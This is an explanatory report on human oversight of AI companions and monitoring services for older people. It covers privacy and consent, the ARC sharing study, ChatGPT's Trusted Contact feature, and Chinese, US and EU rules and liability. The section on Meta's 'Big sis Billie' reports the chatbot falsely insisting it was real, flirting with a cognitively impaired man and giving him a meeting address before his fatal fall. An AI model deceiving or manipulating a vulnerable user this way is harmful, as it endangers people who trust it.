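The journalist Steven Blum wrote about Sensi from a family's perspective in *Architectural Digest* in June 2026. Rowlands (2026) recounts in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, a summary for the website Longreads, that Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. The family had begun to worry about a fall in 2024. Blum's mother once spent a month in an institution that still haunts him, and he wanted his father to be able to stay at home.

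Blum learned of one of his father's near-falls months after it happened, when he read about it in a transcript. His father had not been hurt, so it was not an emergency, but a near-fall is a useful warning. Someone who read about it that week could have checked the rug, his father's slippers and whether a new medicine was making him dizzy.

Sensi's microphones had picked up the event, so the delay was in reviewing it. Relatives who can open a transcript at any time have no deadline for reading it. The problem will grow as services keep more records. Another check-in service, Checkwell Call, stores both transcripts and recordings in a portal for relatives, according to Black Enterprise's *'Checkwell Call' Answers The Call With Senior Wellness Check-Ins* (2026). An archive like this is valuable for working out when a decline began. But to prevent a fall, the service would need to pick out the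 near-fall, report it to a named person and ask a few days later what that person had done.

Even with a prompt alert, Blum could ring his father or the agency, but he lived too far away to go round and move the rug. It makes more sense for the agency to get such an alert first and then tell the son what it has done.

### What people have agreed to

Blum writes that Sensi records his father's coughs, the flush of the toilet and snippets of private conversation. The company responds to privacy concerns by saying that its devices capture only events relevant to care and comply with the health-privacy law HIPAA. It also argues that older people find cameras intrusive and struggle with wearable alarms. Blum and the company can both be right about what is recorded, because frequent flushing may be a sign of a urinary infection and a conversation may reveal confusion. If the company decides what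 is relevant to care, that can include much of a person's private life.

Microphones also pick up people who never signed anything, such as the daughter in Napa, who was not the client. Sensi advertises that its software recognises carers when they do excellent work and gives them short training lessons, so it also assesses employees. A carer who knows this may be kinder, or just quieter. She may also stop talking frankly with the client about the family, even though some clients have nobody else to talk to about it.

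Users of the telephone companions know that they are talking to a machine but may forget who else receives the conversation. Marcus told CBS News that he feels a connection with Meela and now calls it "she". A user who feels this way may not be thinking of the bullet points that go to the medical director. In a sample conversation in ONSCREEN's guide to its app, Joy asks a user called Sally about her medicine and says goodbye without mentioning that a relative can read her answers. A five-second reminder at the start of each call would fix this.

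A single signature is especially unreliable as consent when the person has dementia. Alzheimer's Weekly recommends Meela for people with dementia, and NCOA warns that cognitive decline makes people more vulnerable to scams and to giving away private information. Blum asked for his father's consent, but he also questions whether a man of 86 can fully grasp what he is agreeing to. Age alone doesn't settle that, because many people of 86 understand what a microphone does, and many younger people have only a vague idea of what an AI system can infer from a cough.

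BridgingApps suggests asking the older person to explain how the system works, to check that they understand it, and then letting them make the final decision. Someone with early dementia may soon forget how it works, so her family could explain it again regularly and treat any sign of distress about the device as a refusal, even if she agreed earlier. At some point a relative will have to decide for her. That relative is often the one who receives the transcripts and is reassured by them, so it would help to involve a doctor or another family member in the decision.

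There is also a reasonable case for monitoring someone who can't consent. Without monitoring, she may have to move into a nursing home, where she would have less privacy than at home with a microphone in the kitchen. But this argument depends on how well someone responds to the alerts. If nobody reads them for months, she has lost privacy for very little added safety.

### Whether people say less when others can read along

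In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (November 2026), Viranda, Wang and colleagues asked older people directly about sharing. They had 80 people aged 65 to 80 talk to an experimental voice assistant called ARC over three days. The participants completed 473 sessions of about six minutes each, on subjects such as mood, memory, exercise and their past.

The participants then rated a set of cards from 1 to 7 for how comfortable they were with the use of data each one described. Each card named a type of data and who would use or receive it. The seven types of data included chat history, AI-written summaries, voice recordings, data from wearable devices and memories shared in the sessions. The recipient was a clinician, a care partner (such as a relative or home aide) or the assistant itself.

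Their answers varied with the type of data and the recipient, but they were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data to personalise its support than with it sharing the data with clinicians or care partners. This creates a difficulty for Meela and JoyCalls, which can provide oversight only by passing information to people. It also fits what ElliQ's maker says about how freely users confide in the robot.

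The study doesn't show that people actually hold things back, because participants knew that only the research team could see their data and were rating imagined sharing. Every card gave personalised support as the purpose. Someone who dislikes the idea of her son reading her chat history may still want him to know at once that she has fallen. The sample was also unusual because the researchers recruited online, 89% of participants had already used an AI chatbot, and most reported few memory problems. Viranda and colleagues caution against applying the results to people with mild cognitive impairment.

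A telephone service could run a fairly cheap, direct test of whether users hide problems when relatives can read their conversations. It would randomly assign new users, with their agreement, to have relatives receive full transcripts, short summaries or urgent alerts only, and tell each user which it was. Researchers would then count how often each group mentioned falls, pain and low mood. If the transcript group mentioned fewer falls than the others but went to hospital with just as many injuries, its members would be hiding falls.

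A summary may also contain no bad news because the assistant skipped a subject. In ARC's sessions, the researchers gave the assistant a list of things to cover for each type of session. It seldom wandered off the subject, but it often left out required parts. A relative who reads a summary with no mention of low mood may assume that her father is cheerful, even if his mood never came up. CareCall's dashboard marks such a subject as "unknown", and a text message to the family could do the same.

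Services can also share less. Amazon's *Alexa can now help make the remote caregiving experience easier* describes an earlier system for families that showed relatives what type of thing the person had used the speaker for, such as music, but not what they had said. A mother could complain about her son without him finding out, but he would also not have learned about a near-fall, because the system would have shown only that she had been talking.

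## Meta's "Big sis Billie": a companion with no carer attached

Meela and JoyCalls can alert somebody because a care home or a relative usually sets up the service. Nobody had set up such a service for Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. In March 2025 he fell on his way to meet a chatbot that he took for a woman, and he died three days later. He knew the chatbot from Facebook Messenger, and it was run by Facebook's owner, Meta. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters from the family's account and the chat transcript.

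Users create most of the chatbots on Meta's platforms, but Meta created Billie itself. The company launched "Billie" in 2023 as one of 28 characters, using the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. It deleted the characters less than a year later but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Messenger. This version opened conversations by calling itself the user's older sister and confidante.

### What the family knew

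Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the mental focus to work in a kitchen. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand.

| When | What happened | What the family knew |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | He has bouts of confusion and gets lost near home | His wife, Linda, books a dementia screening, but the first appointment is three months away |
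| Morning of 25 March | He packs for New York and won't say whom he is visiting | He no longer knows anyone there, and Linda suspects a scam |
| During the day | His daughter, Julie, argues with him by phone; Linda takes him on an errand and finally hides his phone | Nothing more about the friend |
| Early evening | His son calls the police, who say they can't stop him; he agrees to carry an Apple AirTag, a tracking device | He still means to go |
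| 8.45 p.m. | He sets off for the station at a jog, with a suitcase | His position on a map |
| Soon after 9.15 p.m. | He falls near a university car park about two miles away | The tracker stops, then reappears at a hospital |
| The next day | The family opens Messenger | The friend was a chatbot |

The family had most of a day's warning. They knew that he was confused and that the trip made no sense, but not who had invited him. His chat with Big sis Billie was at the top of the Messenger inbox on the phone Linda had hidden. Even after the accident, the family looked through his calls and texts first. Linda answered "It's a what?" when her daughter Julie told her that the friend was an AI.

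Nothing in Horwitz's account suggests that anyone at Meta read the conversation while it was going on.

### The warning signs in the chat

The transcript is about a thousand words long, and a reviewer could read it in five minutes. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and many later ones were garbled. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused. At first he addressed it as his sister and said it should visit him. When it said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love", he suggested that they wait until they had met.

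The chatbot then offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could go to it instead, and repeatedly asked whether it was real. It told him it was, and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

Few of his messages would look alarming alone. He had arrived in the United States speaking no English, and plenty of people type badly on a phone, so garbled text is weak evidence of impairment. The danger lay in the combination of his saying he was confused, doubting that his friend existed, and then asking for her address.

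Software that looks for alarming phrases could easily have flagged the wrong message. When the chatbot said it could leave its door unlocked, Wongbandue replied that he was going to have a heart attack. This was probably a figure of speech, like the remarks about being ready to die that cause false alarms in Gyeonggi. A reviewer who saw only that message might have closed the alert. Software that screened only the user's messages would have missed the invitation, because the chatbot wrote it.

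Meta disclosed at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed this notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Disclosure was too easy to overlook both here, where Wongbandue took a machine for a person, and at care.coach, where users sometimes took a person for a machine.

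### What the chatbot caused

The chatbot gave Wongbandue his reason for leaving the house. He had talked about a visit but never expressed a wish for romantic role-play, and the chatbot supplied the definite plan, the address and the promise of a kiss. Julie thinks he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not told him it was real. That seems likely, since he kept asking whether it was.

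That evening he was hurrying through the dark to catch a train to meet somebody who didn't exist. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) describes the chatbot as "linked" to the fall, which is a fair description of an indirect cause. The chatbot did not cause his stroke or the three-month wait for a screening. People with cognitive impairment also get lost and fall when no chatbot is involved, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood.

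The simplest prevention would have been for Meta to stop its chatbots from claiming to be human and from inviting people to meet, which would not have needed a reviewer. Meta's internal rules ran to more than 200 pages, and Horwitz found no restriction on either behavior.

Human oversight might have helped if it had alerted Linda to the chat before her husband packed. She could have gone through it with him, shown him the small "AI" under the name and blocked the account, though he might not have believed her. Horwitz does not report how long before 25 March he asked for the address, so it is unclear how much time she would have had.

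By that evening, neither Linda, who had worked as a nurse, nor his daughter had been able to talk him out of going. According to Linda, the police had no power to keep him at home. His family then watched his position on a map for half an hour, and Linda was about to fetch him by car when the tracker showed him at the hospital. An alert that evening would have told them whom he was going to meet and perhaps given them a better argument, but nobody could have forced him to listen.

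### Why nobody was there to act

Overseeing a companion takes detection, review, a response and a check afterwards, and Billie had no arrangement for any of them.

Detection is harder when the software starts with no information about the user. Seoul surveyed its CareCall users about their health before the first call, and a case manager who orders an ElliQ knows the client. Billie had only what Wongbandue typed, and it kept flirting with him even after he wrote that he had had a stroke.

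He also had no reviewer whose caseload included him. Welfare officers and care-home doctors review conversations because they are responsible for particular people. The operator of a general chatbot accepts anyone with an account and has not taken on that responsibility.

Meta also had no one to call, because he had never named a contact. Even if his Facebook profile identified his wife, Meta had no agreement with him to tell her anything. If anyone at Meta checked what had gone wrong, the product didn't change much as a result. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found Billie still flirting and suggesting a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

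These gaps exist because of who the customer is. A county or a daughter who pays for a companion wants to know how the older person is doing and can demand alerts. The operator of a free chatbot mainly needs people to keep using it. Current and former Meta employees told Horwitz that the company's rules reflected its emphasis on engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

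The number of older people who rely on general chatbots for company is hard to estimate. Most of the older people in the ARC study, an online sample, had already used a chatbot, but that doesn't mean they confided in it. Linda Wongbandue could see a use for AI companions in her age group because many people in it have depression, but she objected to the romance.

### What Meta changed

Meta declined to comment on the death. It confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed passages allowing chatbots to flirt with children, but kept those allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults.

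Politicians also focused on children. Two Republican senators called for a congressional investigation on the day Reuters published the rules (Godoy, 2025, *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report*). A later letter from senators of both parties asked Meta for a mental-health referral system, according to Semafor's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*. Such a system could help adults too, but the letter was mainly about young users.

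Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) says that the company now alerts supervising parents if a teenager's chat with its assistant, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every flagged chat first, and Meta alerts the parent even when the case is ambiguous. For adults, the company said in July 2026 only that it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It already contacts them about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and did so more than 19,000 times the previous year.

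Meta still allows adult role-play. Cole (2026), in *No One Is Like This*, reports that an adult performer tested whether Muse, a newer Meta chatbot, would discourage a fan who pushed past her boundaries, and it encouraged him. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*, Meta responded that Muse is for people aged 18 and over, that conversations run privately on a secure virtual machine, and that it doesn't block legal adult behaviour. An age limit doesn't protect a 76-year-old man with dementia. And if the conversations are so private that Meta's own staff can't open them, no reviewer can read them.

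### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has gone further for adults. In August 2025 it said it was considering letting users opt in to have ChatGPT contact a designated person in severe cases (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). The feature, called Trusted Contact, has been available since May 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can name one adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If monitoring software then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check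 in, without quoting the chat.

OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide. Under either wording, the feature would not have helped Wongbandue, because he wanted to live long enough to meet Billie. It doesn't cover chest pain, a fall, confusion or a suspicious new friend.

| Service | What triggers an alert | Does a person review it first? | Who hears |
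|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, adult with a trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Yes | The contact |
| ChatGPT, planned violence | Imminent risk of serious harm to others | Yes | Police |
| Meta AI, supervised teenager | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Yes | A parent |
| Meta AI, adult (in development in July 2026) | Imminent risk of suicide | Not announced | Emergency services |

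OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) suggests that many people don't know the feature exists. ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. It didn't tell a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said ChatGPT may mention the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. That is a difficult time to choose a contact and wait for them to accept.

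In September 2026 the feature also did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode, though OpenAI said it was working on this. This is a serious gap for older people who would rather talk than type, and it may now affect more people. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that voice use has nearly doubled since the company released a new voice model earlier in the year.

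More than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. If reviewers spent ten minutes on one conversation from each of a million users, they would need about 167,000 hours a week, or nearly 4,800 full-time staff. If only 1% of those users had named a contact (an invented share), reviewing their conversations would still take 48 staff. A small team can therefore cope only if few users name a contact or the software discards most of these conversations before anyone reads them. OpenAI doesn't publish how many serious cases the software discards.

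Reviewers will also disagree. Platformer reports that clinicians advising OpenAI disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. They were judging replies rather than the danger to a user, but danger is hardly easier to judge.

After the review, the response depends on one person seeing the message. OpenAI's help page says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be available right away. A daughter who reads the message learns that her father discussed suicide, but not what he said, so she can't tell a passing remark from a plan until she reaches him.

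### Privacy and the right to be left alone

OpenAI accepts these weaknesses partly to protect privacy. The user chooses the contact and can remove them at any time. OpenAI says conversations go to human review for this purpose only after ChatGPT has told the user. That warning is honest, but it also gives someone who doesn't want help a chance to remove the contact or stop typing.

There is good reason to let people choose a contact in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted to do this while they were thinking clearly. Someone who has chosen a contact has agreed to the interruption, even if she resents it at the time. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to name a contact. People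 seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to burden a contact.

Sending cases to the authorities without such consent can harm the user much more. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. It does refer threats to others, and did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one case, the authorities in Brazil held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A similar referral of Wongbandue's chat would have left out the chatbot's invitation and the address it gave him.

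For older people, the harder question is whether alerts should cover more than suicide risk. Companies could look for signs of confusion, or for plans to send money to a stranger or travel to meet one, and tell the family. But many people of 76 meet partners online, and most would be furious if a technology company told their children. Automatic alerts would also require software to identify dementia from how people write, and it would often be wrong about people using a second language. People who expected such reports might stop confiding in the chatbot, or switch to one with no safeguards.

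Opting in respects those people, but it fails anyone who doesn't recognise his own impairment, and Wongbandue apparently didn't know he was talking to software. A dementia screening would be a natural time to ask patients whether they want to opt in. While the patient can still understand the choice, the doctor or a relative could help him choose a contact and decide what that person should be told, such as signs of confusion or a planned journey, but not romance. Chatbot companies would first have to offer these options, and Wongbandue's screening appointment would still have come too late.

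A rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human or arrange to meet its user can work without anyone reading users' messages. It would have protected Wongbandue without the company needing a diagnosis or someone to contact, so it is the better place to start. But it would not help a man who tells a chatbot that follows the rule that his chest hurts. For him, a company could at least make Trusted Contact work by voice and let him add medical emergencies to the situations it covers. Some governments now go further and require providers to contact someone.

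## What the law requires: China, New York and California

Since 15 July 2026, China has required the provider of an AI companion to notify a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user's life is clearly in danger. New York and California require a companion to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service, but the user has to contact the service.

The Chinese rules cover services that simulate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). They exclude customer service, work assistants and other tools that don't form a continuing emotional bond. A telephone system that only reminds people to take their tablets may therefore be exempt, but one that also comforts a widow is probably covered. The rules do not mention foreign providers, and they are unlikely to apply to companies abroad, according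 to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

### China's draft and final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules in December 2025 and issued the final rules with four other government bodies in April 2026. The website Geopolitechs translated the draft in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* and the final text in *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

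| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User speaks clearly of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 11) | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Article 13) |
| Naming a contact | Compulsory for older users and minors at registration (Article 11) | Part of the information providers must ask all users for (Article 12) |
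| Danger to an older user's life, health or property | The provider notifies the emergency contact and offers a route to counselling or rescue (Article 13) | No separate duty |
| Other protection for older users | Help with setting up an emergency contact (Article 13) | Guidance, prominent safety warnings and prompt answers to requests for help with the service (Article 15) |
| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users (Article 13) | Banned for minors only (Article 14) |
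| Staff | In proportion to the product's scale, purpose and users (Article 8) | In proportion to the service's type, scale and users (Article 9) |
| Fines | None specified (Article 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Article 30) |

The regulators dropped both the takeover duty and the ban on simulating older people's relatives from the final text. Geopolitechs lists both among the requirements that the regulators relaxed, and neither appears in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The regulators also removed human takeover from the list of topics that a provider's safety assessment must cover.

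The draft ban on simulating relatives could have affected products like South Korea's childlike Hyodol doll, if anyone sold them in China. The draft was unclear about whether it covered an invented grandson or only a copy of the user's real one. A copy is more dangerous, because a user might hand over money to a voice she believes is her grandson's. Separate draft rules on digital humans deal with part of this problem. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that those rules would require a person's specific consent before a company used sensitive personal information to build their likeness, and regulate the use of dead people's identities.

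Older users also lost a protection that has attracted less attention. The draft would have required providers to notify the emergency contact of any danger to an older person's health. The final Article 13 applies when a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or is in another extreme situation that threatens life. A heart attack could count as such a situation, but a user who mentions that her chest feels tight has not clearly described one. Article 15 doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only requests for help with using the service.

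The final rules are broader in other ways. Providers must now contact someone when any user faces or has suffered a major financial loss, while the draft required this only for older users. This could help a man of 60 who tells his AI companion that he is about to send his savings to a woman he has never met.

The rules would have only partly helped Wongbandue, who set out to meet Meta's chatbot. Meta would have had to ask him for a contact, but it might never have had to use it, because a trip to New York is neither a financial loss nor a clear threat to life. The ban on emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions fits his case better.

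### The case against a human takeover

Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar, objected that another person suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Singer and Sheehan (2026), who report his objection in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, call the takeover requirement "logistically complicated".

Daum's objection is strong when a stranger takes over without warning. A woman who has told a chatbot things she has never told her family may feel betrayed, and close the app when she most needs help. The objection is weaker if the companion told her at the start that staff could join, or asks whether she would like to talk to a person now. Hippocratic AI's telephone agents already transfer patients to nurses during a call. The final rules don't entirely avoid the problem, since a sudden call from her son could upset her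 just as much.

ChatGPT's figures allow a rough estimate of the staff that a takeover duty would require. About one in 800 of its weekly users expresses suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a companion with 100,000 weekly users would have about 125 such users. If each needed one half-hour takeover (an invented figure), the conversations themselves would take about 63 staff hours a week, less than two full-time jobs.

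But someone in a crisis can't wait in a queue. If *a* is the average number of takeovers under way at once when nobody has to wait, and they begin at random times, the chance that all *n* operators are busy when a new one begins is

(*aⁿ*/*n*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aⁿ*/*n*!).

This formula assumes that users do not wait when everyone is busy. Here *a* is about 0.37 (125 half-hour conversations spread over the 168 hours in a week).

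| Operators on duty | Chance that all are busy | Full-time staff for round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 14.4 |

A service with a million users would need nine operators on duty, or about 43 staff, to keep the chance below 1%. That is three times as many staff for ten times as many users, so the requirement would have burdened small companies most. The draft's trigger was narrower than suicidal thoughts in general, which would reduce the staff needed, but false alarms would increase it because each one also occupies an operator.

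### What a Chinese provider still has to decide

The final rules require a provider to contact somebody but don't require a person to review the case first. A provider could apparently comply by having software text the user's daughter. This is cheap and fast, but the family receives every false alarm. OpenAI's optional trusted-contact feature has trained staff review a case before notifying the contact.

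The rules set no time limit for "promptly", no procedure for when the daughter's phone is off, and no requirement to check later that help arrived. Providers generally may not share users' conversations with third parties unless the law provides for it or the user has expressly agreed. A cautious company would therefore tell the daughter that her father may be in danger, but not send her the chat.

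Technical standards may settle some of these questions. Singer and Sheehan report that while the rules were still in draft, China's cybersecurity standards committee asked for proposals for a standard to accompany them. Hong Yanqing, a committee member, suggested that a conversation should count as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the software detects emotions, what it detects affects its replies, and it follows a structured empathetic style. A check-in call that asks only fixed questions about meals would probably not count, even though its users may be just as much at risk.

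How far a company should intervene is also unsettled. Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of a research centre on AI governance, says in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that regulators will have to keep working out how to balance protecting users with respecting their autonomy. An older person who has to name a contact may choose an old friend so that her children don't hear about her low moods. This may work well if the friend can be reached.

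The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Even the maximum is probably less than a year's pay for the five workers needed to keep one person on duty at all times. An order to stop registering new users or to close the service is a greater threat to a company.

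Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how they identify and respond to users in extreme situations, the ages of their users, and their protections for older people. A regulator could use it to ask who contacts a user's family during the night.

Some companies may withdraw a feature rather than staff it. On the day the rules took effect, Xinhua reported that three large Chinese AI services, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced they were suspending their AI agent features, but it did not give their reasons. A psychologist quoted in the article says older adults and children are more likely than others to become emotionally attached to AI. Attached users can experience a closure as a loss, and the rules require providers to give notice where they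 can.

### New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies that operate AI companions to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

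New York's law specifies little else about what a protocol should contain. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't define "reasonable" beyond requiring the referral, or explain what counts as an expression of self-harm. The operator therefore has to decide whether its software should respond to a remark about being ready to die.

LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) describes an earlier version of the proposal that also covered physical and financial harm to other people. The section now in force does not cover these harms. Even the earlier version would not have covered a user who had fallen or whose son was taking her money.

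California's law, SB 243, took effect in early 2026. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), it also requires a crisis protocol and a referral, and operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Families can use these details to check what a companion is supposed to do in a crisis before they buy it. The law exempts some voice assistants on consumer devices if they don't sustain a relationship from one conversation to the next and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. This exemption could cover a speaker that only plays music and sets timers, but almost certainly not a companion that remembers the user's late husband.

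| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Clear danger to life, or major financial loss | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Must a human review the case? | No | No | No |
| Must the provider contact anyone? | Yes, a guardian or emergency contact | No | No |
| Main enforcement | Government orders and fines | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by users |

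New York's penalty is up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, and could exceed China's maximum fine within three days. But only the state can enforce it, and Mondaq's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect* notes that users have no right to sue under the law.

Mitrani describes the systems the law covers as those that hold sustained, personalised conversations simulating a human relationship, and New York's ElliQ robots appear to fit that description. If ElliQ's script for a mental-health crisis includes a crisis line, the robot may well comply with the law even though nobody at the state's Office for the Aging hears about the conversation.

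From 1 July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*. The number of referrals alone won't show how many of the people referred reached a counsellor or how many suicidal users the software missed.

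Duball reported in July 2026, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, that a range of other state legislatures had followed with similar laws on disclosure and user safety.

### When the EU's oversight duty applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Geopolitechs explains in its article on the Chinese draft that a companion can fall into that class if it is used in a sensitive area such as healthcare, but an ordinary consumer companion doesn't automatically do so.

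The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls or decides which ones get an ambulance first. A smart speaker that ranked cries for help for the ambulance service could therefore qualify. The list also includes systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. This could cover a companion that infers low mood from a user's tone, but not one that infers it only from her words, though that companion could still be high-risk for other reasons. Software that counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment is also high-risk, which could cover a companion sold to monitor heart failure.

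Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties concern control of the software and don't set a deadline for reading an alert or require anyone to telephone the user, so a care provider could train its supervisor well and still have nobody on duty after working hours.

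In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. The high-risk class may also grow, as 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want it to include AI companions explicitly.

From 2 August 2026, according to Duball, ordinary companions must disclose that they are not human. The Act also bans systems that exploit age-related weaknesses to influence someone's behaviour in harmful ways. A companion that used a widower's confusion to sell him things could break that rule even if it was not high-risk.

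### When a reviewer reads about abuse

A reviewer may learn from a transcript that a user's son hits her or has taken her bank card. In the United States, state law determines whether the reviewer must report this. California's reporting duty, in section 15630 of its Welfare and Institutions Code, applies to health practitioners, "care custodians" and people who have taken on responsibility for an older person's care, among others. Care custodians include staff of organisations that provide health or social services to older people.

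The duty arises when such a person, in the course of their work, learns of apparent abuse, reasonably suspects it or hears about it from the older person. The test does not require them to be in the room, so reading a transcript can be enough. They must report by telephone or online immediately or as soon as practicable. If they report by telephone, they must also send a written report within two working days. Failure to report is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $1,000 or both. The penalties are higher if the victim dies or suffers serious injury.

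A home-care agency owner in Napa who hears, through Sensi's microphones, a carer threatening a client would almost certainly have to report it. So would a nurse in a Californian care home who read about abuse in a resident's call summary. The duty is personal, so telling a manager is not enough. It is less clear whether a reviewer at a technology company has this duty. If the company sells regular welfare checks on older people, a court might regard that as a social service. A contractor who screens conversations for a general chatbot probably has no such duty, though anyone may report voluntarily. It is also unclear how the state would enforce the duty abroad, for example against an advocate in the Philippines who types for an on-screen pet in California.

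California's definition of neglect also covers older people who fail to look after themselves. A transcript in which a user says she has stopped eating could therefore require a report, even though nobody has mistreated her.

In California, doctors, nurses and psychotherapists don't have to report abuse that a patient with dementia describes if they know of no independent evidence of it and, in their clinical judgement, believe it didn't happen. Other care workers don't have this exception. They must report a reasonable suspicion of abuse and leave the investigation to adult protective services.

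The duty to report abuse falls on people and depends on what they know. If a user tells her AI companion about abuse and no person reads the transcript, probably no individual has to report it. A company that reviews fewer conversations therefore creates fewer legal duties for its staff. A law could correct this by requiring companies that screen conversations for health problems to screen for abuse as well and have a person review the results.

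### Who is liable for an unanswered alert

None of these companion laws specifies who is liable if a user reports chest pain over a weekend and nobody reads the software's alert until Monday. In most American states, the user's family would have to sue for negligence and show that the company or agency owed the user a duty of care, that it failed in that duty and that this failure caused the injury.

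People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but they can acquire one by starting to help. Under a widely used rule in section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who undertakes a service needed for another person's safety must perform it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if the other person is harmed by relying on the service. A user would have a much stronger case if she didn't ring 911 because the companion had told her that a nurse would call than if it had told her to ring 911 herself.

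The records could show when the alert arrived and when somebody opened it. Proving that the delay in opening it caused the injury would be harder. If the user had a stroke in her sleep and the alert came hours later, a prompt response might have made no difference.

The supplier will also cite its contract in its defense. The terms of both care.coach and ElliQ's manufacturer disclaim responsibility for emergencies. Such terms can defeat many claims, but not all. In California, a company generally can't use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, which might include leaving hundreds of urgent alerts unread for weeks. A county that switched on the alerts but assigned nobody to read them could also be sued, though special rules often limit lawsuits against public bodies.

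SB 243 gives Californians a separate right to sue a company that harms them by breaking that law. This could help the family of a man whose companion had no suicide protocol. It wouldn't help if the companion gave him the crisis line's number, as the law requires, but an optional alert to his daughter failed.

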